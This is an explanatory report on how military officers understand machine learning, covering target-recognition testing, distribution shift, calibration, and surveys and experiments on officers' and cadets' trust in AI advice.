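# How military leaders understand machine learning, and how that affects the buying, testing and authorisation of AI

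## How does a learned system differ from ordinary software and from a person?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer derives its own procedure from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use it to search imagery, translate speech and recommend targets, but few of the officers and officials who make decisions about these systems have built one. For example, a general may have to approve or refuse a new target recogniser, a program that marks likely tanks, trucks and missile launchers in drone images. The program may have labelled 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly in trials, but how well it would do in another country or season depends on how it works. To judge this, the general will use a mental model, a working idea of how a thing behaves that people use to predict what it will do.

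The general could easily misunderstand the recogniser in two ways, both of which matter well before the program reaches a brigade. One is to treat it as ordinary software and assume that a pass in the trials settles how it will behave in use. The other is to picture it looking at the ground more or less as a soldier does, only faster.

### Who makes the decisions

By the time the general sees the trial results, other people have already bought the recogniser and chosen how to test it. In the United States, a program manager runs each purchase. Since a reorganisation that Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025, the program manager answers directly to a portfolio acquisition executive, who is responsible for a group of programs. According to *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026), Hegseth described this executive as the "single accountable official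 for portfolio outcomes", with authority to trade cost, schedule and performance against one another to get equipment to the troops sooner. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation* reports that the service has appointed such executives for all 17 of its portfolios.

Test and evaluation is a military's formal process for checking whether a system works and is fit for use. Government test teams carry out developmental testing while engineers are still building the system, and an operational test agency later tries it under conditions meant to resemble real use. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued by the Pentagon's director of operational testing, sets out how operational test agencies should handle AI and reserves for the director the power to approve exceptions for systems on a special oversight list.

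Responsibility for authorisation is divided. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires a senior review of certain autonomous weapons before formal development and another before fielding. Commanders decide much of the rest, including how far their staffs may rely on decision support systems, software that recommends targets, plans or assessments to a human who decides.

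President Trump made "Department of War" a secondary title for the Department of Defense by executive order in September 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, 2025). Changing the legal name takes an act of Congress, and *House votes for Department of War renaming* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would make the change.

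### What training produces

A programmer who wants a fuel warning writes a rule that turns on a light when the tank falls below ten percent. Anyone who knows the programming language can read the rule and see its threshold. A lot of older AI works this way too, including expert systems, which chain together hand-written rules. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes all of it as "just software", which testers can test using their usual methods.

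No one can write down a comparable rule for what a tank looks like from the air. So developers collect many pictures, have people label them, and set up a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out arbitrary, so the model's first answers are useless. In each training step, the computer runs a picture through the model and measures how far the output is from the correct label. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. After enough repetitions, the outputs mostly match the labels. Other forms of training don't use labels, and may instead score how well a whole task went, but they also produce a file of fitted numbers. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of these numbers, and an engineer generally cannot tell what one does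 by looking at it.

The recogniser is therefore a learned system, because its behaviour comes largely from a model fitted to data. Policy does not always separate such systems from the older kind. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) complains that neither policymakers nor machine-learning researchers clearly distinguish conventional autonomous weapons from those that run on modern AI. The word "autonomous" describes what people have delegated to a machine, but it does not specify whether the machine works by written rules or fitted weights, which a tester needs to know.

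Engineers call running a trained model "inference". The model's weights usually don't change during inference. The model takes in a new picture and computes a raw score for each label, which might be 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for launcher. The standard way to convert these scores to percentages is to raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide each result by their sum. This gives roughly 94 percent for tank, 5 percent for truck and under 2 percent for launcher, and the operator sees "tank, 94%".

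That confidence score should be read as a probability of being right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the pictures that score about 94 percent, about 94 in 100 should show the object named. The arithmetic does not guarantee this, because it only makes the shares add up to 100 percent across the available labels. A simple recogniser with only these three labels must therefore divide all its confidence among them, even when the picture shows a combine harvester.

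Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Combine harvesters, snow, a steeper camera angle or a new camouflage pattern can all cause it. Training fits the model's weights to the examples supplied and does not directly constrain how the model handles other inputs. If the trial pictures came from the same stock as the training pictures, the 95 percent score measures how well the model handles pictures from that stock. Performance can drop steeply on other pictures, as the US Air Force found with an experimental target recogniser in 2021.

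### Repeatable, yet hard to predict

The software assumption is the belief that a learned system is like conventional software, so that passing its tests once shows how it will behave in use. A model like the recogniser can be written as y = f(x; w), where x is the picture, w the weights and y the output. With w fixed, the same x can give the same y every time. An officer can therefore be right to call such a system deterministic, and the objection critics sometimes make to the software assumption, that AI is "non-deterministic", is wrong in this case.

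Even if a model always gives the same output for the same input, and has done well on a few thousand test inputs, its output for a new input is still unknown. Repeatability only means that an identical input will produce the same output again, so a model that mistakes a certain kind of school bus for a missile launcher may do so every time.

Conventional software also fails on untested inputs, but testers can more easily infer how it will behave on them from the inputs they did test. For the fuel warning, a tester reads the rule and checks readings of nine, ten and eleven percent. An aircraft tester knows from physics that behaviour changes smoothly across most altitudes and speeds, and expects trouble near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense compares machine learning with aircraft in its guidebook and concludes that for most machine learning no theory predicts where the equivalent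 of the sound barrier lies. The regions where a learned system performs badly can be scattered throughout its operating range, not just at the edges, where a careful tester would look.

Testers cannot try every possible input. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of those would be meaningless static, but there would still be far more meaningful images than any trial could test.

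A slight change in the input can also change a learned system's output sharply, and two frames from the same drone, a second apart, are different inputs. Testers may therefore be unable to recreate the exact input that caused a failure, even though the model would give the same output if it received that input again. The guidebook calls this "practical irreproducibility". Standard test designs sample selected points and assume smooth behaviour in between, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. This warning carries more weight here than an outside critic's would, because it comes from the department's own engineering guidance. The general's 95 percent is an average, so it is a poor guide to the worst case, which testers have to look for separately.

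Language models, the systems behind chatbots, add a different kind of variation. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, much as the recogniser does with its three labels. The software around it then often draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that even this randomness is controlled, because it comes from a pseudo-random number generator. If the generator's state, the weights, the input, the selection procedure and the numerical environment all stay the same, the text repeats exactly. The variation matters more when the model acts as an agent, calling tools and working from the results, because one different token early on can lead to a different search or command. A live database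 or web page can also change between two runs, whatever the generator's settings.

The output can still vary between runs when the random draw is switched off and the software always takes the top-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, at the usual precision of about sixteen digits, adding 1 to ten quadrillion and then subtracting ten quadrillion gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Busy servers process many users' requests together, and the order of addition is adjusted to suit the batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is picked, and the text diverges from there.

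A test result applies only to the set of weights that was tested, and retraining changes the weights and therefore the behaviour. The Department of Defense warns testers in its manual that several training runs on the same data can yield different models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may put a new version behind an unchanged product name. Staff at a headquarters that uses a commercial language model over a network may therefore not know when the weights have changed.

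### Where the human comparison comes from

The humanlike assumption is the belief that an AI system understands, generalises and errs as a person would. Like the software assumption, it arises because nobody can test every case, so leaders have to guess how the system will behave in the rest, and a person is the most familiar model to use. This method works for people. A recruit who can pick out a tank in twenty desert photographs will almost certainly manage in snow, and instructors can rely on a short exam because they know from experience how human skill carries over. The recogniser's score on the same photographs does not justify the same inference.

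The field's name invites comparison with people. Carchidi (2022), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Made in Humanity's Image?*, an essay for the defence publication War on the Rocks, remarked that the term "artificial intelligence" naturally brings to mind its natural counterpart. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead, and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has become the Super Intelligence Office. The order does not mark a technical milestone, and some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. It is too early to know whether the label will change what officers expect of the products that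 carry it, but it is unlikely to lower their expectations.

Technical terms can also suggest that a system has a mind of its own. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Humans in Military Decision-Making* lists "training", "learning" and "memory" among them. Carchidi discusses an example from Edgar Jatho, a US Navy commander, and Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School, who object to calling what a target recogniser does "recognition". A person looking for tanks combines sight with memory and can reason that a tracked vehicle parked beside a barn at harvest time is probably not a tank, whereas the program matches patterns from its data. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* recommends that purchase specifications leave out verbs like "see" and state the image conditions, the required performance and the tolerable error.

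Contests against people can also shape how military leaders see AI. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, some Chinese military officials took it as a sign that AI could handle analysis and strategy as complex as war demands. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA set an AI pilot against an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, partly to earn pilots' respect. Carchidi grants that such wins show real skill at the task in question, but denies that they show much more. He compares them to teaching people the waggle dance of bees, which some might perform well without learning anything about a bee's mental life.

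In his 2022 essay, Carchidi cited the researcher Gary Marcus's view that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, was "hitting a wall", but AI has kept improving since then. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) records gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. The same summary of an international expert review also calls AI performance "jagged", with failures at some seemingly simple tasks, so that part of Carchidi's argument still holds. A gold medal in mathematics is good evidence that a person can do easier things, but an AI system that does well at hard tasks may still fail at easy ones, so each skill needs its own test. Assuming that AI is humanlike can therefore mislead people about a very capable system as well as a weak one.

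Fluent language is probably now the strongest source of misunderstanding. In *The Evolution of How We Interpret (and Misinterpret) AI*, Carchidi (2025) revisited his essay after three years and observed that people had come to equate "AI" almost entirely with large language models, and that defence organisations had shifted to interpreting and integrating those models. An officer whose idea of AI comes from a chatbot has used a system that produces fluent explanations of its answers and apologies for its errors. A target recogniser produces neither, and the chatbot's explanation is itself generated text that may not describe how the answer was produced.

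### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst accepts "tank, 94%" without looking at the picture. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, an analyst might ignore the program after it labels a shed as a launcher. Both terms describe behaviour, while the two assumptions are beliefs about the system, and one belief can lead to either behaviour. Someone who judges the recogniser as they would a colleague may defer to it because it seems confident. The same person may dismiss it after one absurd error, because a human who mistook a shed for a launcher would be incompetent.

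Commanders can't identify automation bias or algorithm aversion without knowing how accurate the machine and the person are under the conditions at hand. Suppose a recogniser is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, while an unaided analyst is right 85% of the time in clear weather and 80% in fog. An analyst who always defers to the program does well in clear weather but shows automation bias in fog, while one who always overrules it shows algorithm aversion in clear weather but sound judgement in fog. If the program and the analysts were tested only in clear weather, a general can't tell from the results which analyst to correct in fog.

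## What do officers believe about AI?

Analysts may rely on a recogniser too much or too little, depending partly on what they and the officers above them believe about it. Researchers have begun to study these beliefs, mainly among American officers and cadets. The people they studied are selective about AI. Senior officers want a human to keep some control over it, and West Point cadets follow bad machine advice less often than civilians of the same age. But the researchers asked about trust and observed whether people took advice, and hardly asked what officers think a model is. Their findings are therefore only indirect evidence about the software assumption and the humanlike assumption.

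### What senior officers want from a system

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a survey experiment that Lushenko ran in October 2023 at the US Army War College, where he teaches, and the Naval War College. The services send selected officers to these schools in mid-career, and the military draws its future generals and admirals from this group. Most participants were between 36 and 55. An earlier account, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer rated nine scenarios, so the more than 800 ratings come from fewer than 100 people. Lushenko calls them a convenience sample, meaning that he surveyed officers he could reach rather than choosing them at random from the force.

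The method is a conjoint experiment, which works out how much each feature of a thing matters to people by varying many features at once. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. The survey then filled in nine attributes at random:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
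- the precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of friendly troops saved
- the contribution to the mission
- who regulates the technology
- which other country has adopted it

Each officer rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), then read another random combination. Because every attribute was assigned at random, Lushenko could compare the average rating for fully autonomous systems with the average for systems under shared control and attribute the difference to autonomy. He rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

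| What changed in the scenario | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision: maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy: full instead of shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Regulation: international instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose: intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: high instead of medium | +0.05 |

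Civilian deaths changed officers' trust in a system by more than a full step, and no other factor in the table changed it by as much as half a step. Officers also trusted a system more when it saved many friendly troops. Neither the platform nor another country's use of the technology made a clear difference, even when that country was China or Russia.

The officers in Lushenko's study seem to have wanted some regulation of AI, whether international or American. Their average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a gap well within chance. Lushenko stresses their wish for international oversight, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The officers trusted systems under shared control (0.68) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59) or manually operated ones. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but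 then conceded that AI is a big part of the future.

These averages are less negative than the comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, even fully autonomous systems scored above 0.5. Of the averages he reports, only the one for the highest level of civilian deaths (0.47) was below neutral.

The experiment also made the officers' decision much easier than a real one, because the scenario gave the system's precision and the number of people it killed. A general deciding whether to field the target recogniser has to predict both, and a wrong mental model leads to wrong predictions. One respondent wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. That demand is sensible, but it treats precision as the same in all conditions. The survey presented precision that way too, so the answer does not show that the officer holds the software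 assumption.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic deliberation, where leaders debate whether and how to use force, but the officers he surveyed were rating an Army technology that might carry out strikes or relay communications. He argues that attitudes probably carry over between levels of war, and suggests that researchers who doubt this rerun the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, it is safer to read the results as evidence about attitudes to battlefield equipment.

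### Supporting a system without trusting it

Officers will sometimes support a technology they don't trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports this finding from a separate experiment, run at the same two colleges in the same month. Lushenko divided the officers into five groups. Four read about AI that made either tactical (battlefield) or strategic decisions, overseen by either humans or machines. The fifth, a baseline group, read a version without those details. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

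Trust was lowest for AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8 percent below the baseline group. Support for that arrangement was 18.3 percent below the baseline. When humans oversaw the strategic decisions, trust was 10.5 percent below the baseline. Of the four arrangements, officers most supported AI that made tactical decisions under machine oversight, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. This arrangement is called "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body.

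Lushenko suspects that officers, whatever their private doubts, feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare that the Army and Navy are already planning for. That may be so, but officers could also support a technology they don't trust without feeling any pressure. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected. A commander could expect a robot to break down often and still want it, because the alternative is to send a soldier. Under either explanation, a senior officer's approval of a system is poor evidence that the officer expects it to work.

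He describes the officers in this second experiment as generally distrustful, which seems inconsistent with the averages above the midpoint in the conjoint study. One possible reason is that the conjoint scenarios told officers the outcomes, many of them good, and so gave them less to fear. The experiments also produced different results on the supposed arms race. In the five-group study, officers who worried about falling behind other countries tended to trust AI more, but telling officers in the conjoint study that an adversary had the technology made no difference. The conjoint result deserves more weight on this point because what each officer was told was assigned at random. The five-group result is only a correlation, and enthusiasm for AI could just as well cause the worry about falling behind.

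### A little knowledge

People's stated trust in a machine may differ from how they act when it disagrees with them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024) tested behaviour directly, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The participants were members of the general public, not soldiers, but the study supplied a theory about knowledge of AI and the test that researchers later gave to cadets.

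In the test, participants learn to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they play ten more rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features are partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, after they answer, they hear from an adviser, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and may change their answer. The adviser has either "undergone extensive testing and training" or is still in testing. Which adviser appears and whether the advice is right are random.

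The researchers also combined participants' answers about their background in AI into an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. With AI advice, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a modest background and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overestimate how much they understand. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too readily, and people who know a lot have learned when to check it.

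The theory is plausible, and if true it would be a problem for any armed force whose leaders have had one briefing on AI. But the evidence is weaker than the neat curve suggests. Switching measures reliance, so it includes both people who rightly accept a correction and people who wrongly abandon a correct answer. A switching rate of 25 percent does not in itself show more bias than a rate of 16 percent. There is also little data at the top of the index, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The typical respondent was near the peak of the curve.

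Horowitz and Kahn also assessed the quality of decisions among people who had done poorly in practice. They looked at cases where advice changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The share that changed from wrong to right rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. Because the advice was right or wrong by chance, following it blindly would tend to produce 50 percent. In the war college data, Lushenko found that more educated officers trusted AI less, which is consistent with this result but is only a correlation.

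### West Point cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents in the 2022 nine-country data who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

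The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians. In the main comparison, cadets switched about one answer in fifteen (a rate of 0.065) and civilians about one in nine (0.116). Kahn and colleagues also list rates of 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for civilians in their summary statistics, and do not explain why these are about twice as high. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians. The breakdowns by type of adviser correspond to the lower rates.

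Cadets switched at a rate of 0.085 when the adviser had been extensively tested and 0.046 when it was still in testing. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (0.117 and 0.114). Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets have "justified confidence", meaning that their expectations of a system match its real accuracy.

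The experiment can't quite show that. Whether the advice was right was decided at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets couldn't have known this, and it was reasonable for them to go by the description. But they were responding to a statement about testing, and a person who holds the software assumption would respond in the same way. The cadets were also told that the adviser had trained and tested "under these conditions", whereas in a real headquarters an officer usually has to find out whether the test conditions match the conditions outside.

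The researchers measured mistakes in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer by eye. They counted it as automation bias when someone switched their answer to follow wrong advice from the AI, and as algorithm aversion when someone failed to follow correct advice. Automation bias occurred in 3.9 percent of cadets' rounds (20 of 516) and 9.0 percent of civilians' (143 of 1,592), a statistically significant difference. The rates of algorithm aversion were almost identical, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians.

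The aversion figures look unreliable. A cadet who has already given the right answer has no reason to change it when the AI agrees, so keeping it is not evidence of aversion. Kahn and colleagues state that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals suggest otherwise. Four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI adviser, so 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each should have met one about 524 times, very close to the 516 rounds in the analysis. If the advice was right in about half of those rounds, 229 cases of aversion would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. It seems much more likely that many of them had already got the answer right. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that cadets are as prone to algorithm aversion as civilians, or that either group is more prone to it than to automation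 bias.

The evidence for automation bias is stronger. In easy rounds where the AI gave wrong advice, the predicted error rate was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for several differences between the groups. These rates are about double the earlier ones, mainly because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right and following it could not cause an error.

### Why the cadets may have done better

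Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, made the cadets more discerning, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. They did not compare cadets who had this training with cadets who hadn't. The cadets also differed from the civilians in several other ways, and some of those could account for the result.

The most troublesome difference between the cadets and the civilians is skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent, which is barely better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Someone who is more or less guessing loses nothing by deferring to an adviser, and deferring is sensible if the adviser sounds competent. People who can see the wing tips clearly have good reason to keep their own answer. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice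 round wrong switched their answers on AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds give only a rough estimate of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the effect of skill. The researchers also adjusted for background in AI, which did not predict automation bias once they accounted for which group a person belonged to. This weakens the view that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

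The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots came into common use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. The first point answers worries about the task well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that people in 2025 had seen more wrong answers from AI and had grown warier of its advice. The groups also differed in their makeup, with men accounting for 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

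Cadets also differ from the people who buy and authorise AI. They are about 22 years old, and the test casts them as an operator with ten seconds to decide about one aircraft. A portfolio acquisition executive has months, test reports and a budget to spend. Some evidence suggests that age and rank matter. In November 2023, Lushenko gave his conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers. They trusted AI more than the war college officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Results for cadets may therefore not hold for colonels, and the two groups of cadets may also differ from each other.

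In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point study and a former Pentagon official, said that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The article describes automation bias in the study as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the experiment had no chatbot, only a line of text reporting what an algorithm had concluded. This small error fits Carchidi's observation about how people now use the word "AI".

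### Officers outside the United States

Evidence from other armed forces is sparse, and most of it concerns ethics. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues of senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College, and reports that the British officers weighed much the same factors as the American officers he studied when considering AI at different levels of war. Judging by its title, however, the British study is about human augmentation, the use of technology to extend what a soldier's body or mind can do. Officers may not view a target recogniser as they would an implant or an exoskeleton, so the study is weak support for the claim that British and American officers think alike about AI.

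Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. Their paper, *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on how acceptable the officers found the use of AI in war. Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* uses a 2019 survey of officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy to examine what risks and benefits they saw in autonomous weapons. Both studies cover people who will have to work with these systems, but officers' views on whether a weapon is acceptable or dangerous reveal little about how they think it works.

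The Chinese participants in the aircraft experiment were urban members of the public, so their answers do not show what officers of the People's Liberation Army think. If Chinese commanders understand AI differently from American ones, these experiments would not have detected the difference.

### From trust to mental models

Surveys of how much officers trust an AI system do not show what they believe about it, because the same level of trust can rest on quite different beliefs. Suppose two colonels both rate their trust in a vehicle-recognition program at 4 out of 5. One has read the trial results and assumes they are enough to show that the program is reliable, as they would be for a fuel warning. The other has watched the program find a truck under a camouflage net and concluded that it knows what a truck is. The two colonels would misjudge the program in different situations.

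The background questions in the aircraft experiments come closest to measuring what people think AI is. Kahn and colleagues print the quiz, which has two questions. The first asks which of several statements about AI are correct, including that machine learning is a type of AI and that AI includes techniques that let systems learn without explicit programming. The second asks for the main types of AI, and the intended answer is presumably supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Only 33 of the 236 cadets (14 percent) got both fully right. That was far better than the general public, but modest for people whose academy had just spent a year on the theme of humans and machines. The quiz mostly tests vocabulary, however, and a cadet could know the term "supervised learning" and still expect a model trained on tanks in the desert to recognise them in snow.

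Some of the attitude questions come closer to testing whether people think of AI as humanlike. Kahn and colleagues asked whether AI is dangerous and whether it is "sinister", a word that suggests bad intentions. Net agreement (the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree) that AI is sinister was −32.8 among the cadets and +6.9 among the civilians. For "dangerous", it was +36.2 among the cadets and +16.2 among the civilians. The cadets also tended to doubt that AI is on balance more accurate than humans (−6.9), while the civilians tended to believe it (+26.6). The researchers conclude that the cadets worry about what AI does without attributing malice to it. This is encouraging, but "sinister" is a loose word that people may also apply to the companies and governments behind a technology.

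A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell officers that the recogniser scored 95 percent in summer trials, then ask what they expect it to score in winter, from a steeper camera angle, or after the contractor retrains it. They could also ask whether a system that identifies a half-hidden launcher can be relied on to identify one in plain view. An officer who answered "95" for every condition would be making the software assumption. An officer who said yes to the launcher question because a visible launcher must be easier to spot would be making the humanlike assumption.

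## Why can a learned system pass its tests and fail in the field?

With conventional software, engineers have ways to draw conclusions from a passed test about cases they never ran. Most of these methods depend on a person having written the program's rules, and nobody wrote the rules that the recogniser follows. An officer who expects it to score 95 percent in winter because it did so in summer is applying reasoning that works fairly well for conventional software to a system that lacks those written rules.

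### How engineers verify conventional software

Engineers building a program to work an emergency brake might start with a written requirement that the brake must engage when a sensor reading rises above a threshold, unless someone has switched on an override. A programmer turns this into code, and the team keeps a table linking the requirement to its code and tests. NASA calls this "bidirectional traceability", because a reviewer can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or trace them back to the requirement. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, also demands links in both directions between requirements and tests.

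Next, testers measure coverage, or how much of the code their tests have exercised. For safety-critical code, NASA's *SWE-219* requires full "modified condition/decision coverage", which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The brake decision has two conditions (the reading is too high, the override is off), and three tests are enough. The brake should engage when both conditions are true, but not when only one is. A decision with ten separate conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

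When a programmer changes the code, testers rerun the old tests to check that nothing else has broken, which is called regression testing. The traceability table helps them see which parts the change could affect.

In a learned system, no line of code carries out a requirement such as "label missile launchers correctly". The recogniser's code multiplies and adds numbers in much the same way for every picture, so a single photograph with no launcher in it could exercise nearly all of the code. Testers could truthfully report full code coverage without knowing whether the system can recognise launchers. The system uses its learned weights to tell a launcher from a truck, and a reviewer can't trace the requirement to any of them.

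*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, quotes an aviation report that describes the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper attributes much of the difficulty to output that varies from run to run, but the link also fails for the recogniser, which always gives the same output for the same input.

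### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known military example is a test of an experimental target recogniser, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in late 2021 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence suggested 90 percent. He blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data, and did not think the result was a reason to stop work on target recognition.

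Defense One called the change a "subtle tweak", but the sensor, the number of missiles and the viewing angle all changed together. The test therefore can't show which of them did the damage. It does show distribution shift, and the shift can take several forms. Write p(x) for how often each kind of picture turns up, and p(y|x) for the chance that label y is correct for picture x. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) sorts shifts by which of these quantities changes:

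- In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but the correct labels don't. A missile seen from overhead is still a missile, so the Air Force case was mostly of this kind.
- In a label shift, the proportions of the labels change, for instance because launchers are much rarer in the field than in the trial.
- In a concept shift, the pictures stay the same but the correct label changes.

*Help Wanted*, Carol Kuntz's article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives an example of the last kind. An accurate detector of enemy tanks was trained on pictures of Russian tanks, and then a member of the American coalition brings Russian tanks of its own. The tanks look just as they did in training, but "enemy" is now the wrong label for some of them, and more images of Russian tanks would not fix this.

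The confidence figure matters as much as the accuracy. If the program had labelled 100 overhead pictures at 90 percent confidence each, it would have been right on about 25 of them, when a well-calibrated program would have been right on about 90. An analyst with orders to check labels below 80 percent confidence would not have checked any of them.

Engineers summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. An error of zero means perfect calibration. In this simplified version of the Air Force case, with every prediction in one bin, the error is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.

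### Newer recognisers

Image models have improved a great deal since 2021, so the old figures are a poor guide to what a current recogniser would score. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, ran something close to a controlled version of the Air Force test on a modern network. The study used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The images showed 40 types of civilian vehicle, so random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time. Shaya trained networks on images taken at some depression angles (how steeply the radar points down) and tested them on images taken at others.

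| Gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one training angle) | 83–89% |
| 15 degrees | 57% |
| 30 degrees | 39% |
| 45 degrees | 26% |

Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. Each network had only 230 images per vehicle type, so a well-funded program with more images might lose less accuracy. There is still a physical reason to expect some loss. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle produce the strongest echoes.

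Shaya also checked what the networks were using to tell vehicles apart. When a blank square covered every vehicle in both training and testing, a network still named the right type 63 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for whole pictures, because the ground around a vehicle indicated its type. On scenes that were not in the training data, accuracy on whole pictures fell to 23 percent, while a network that saw only the vehicle reached 31 percent. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the image collection, had already pointed to interference from the background, and Shaya measured it. A general who saw only the 91 percent figure could not tell that part of it came from the background.

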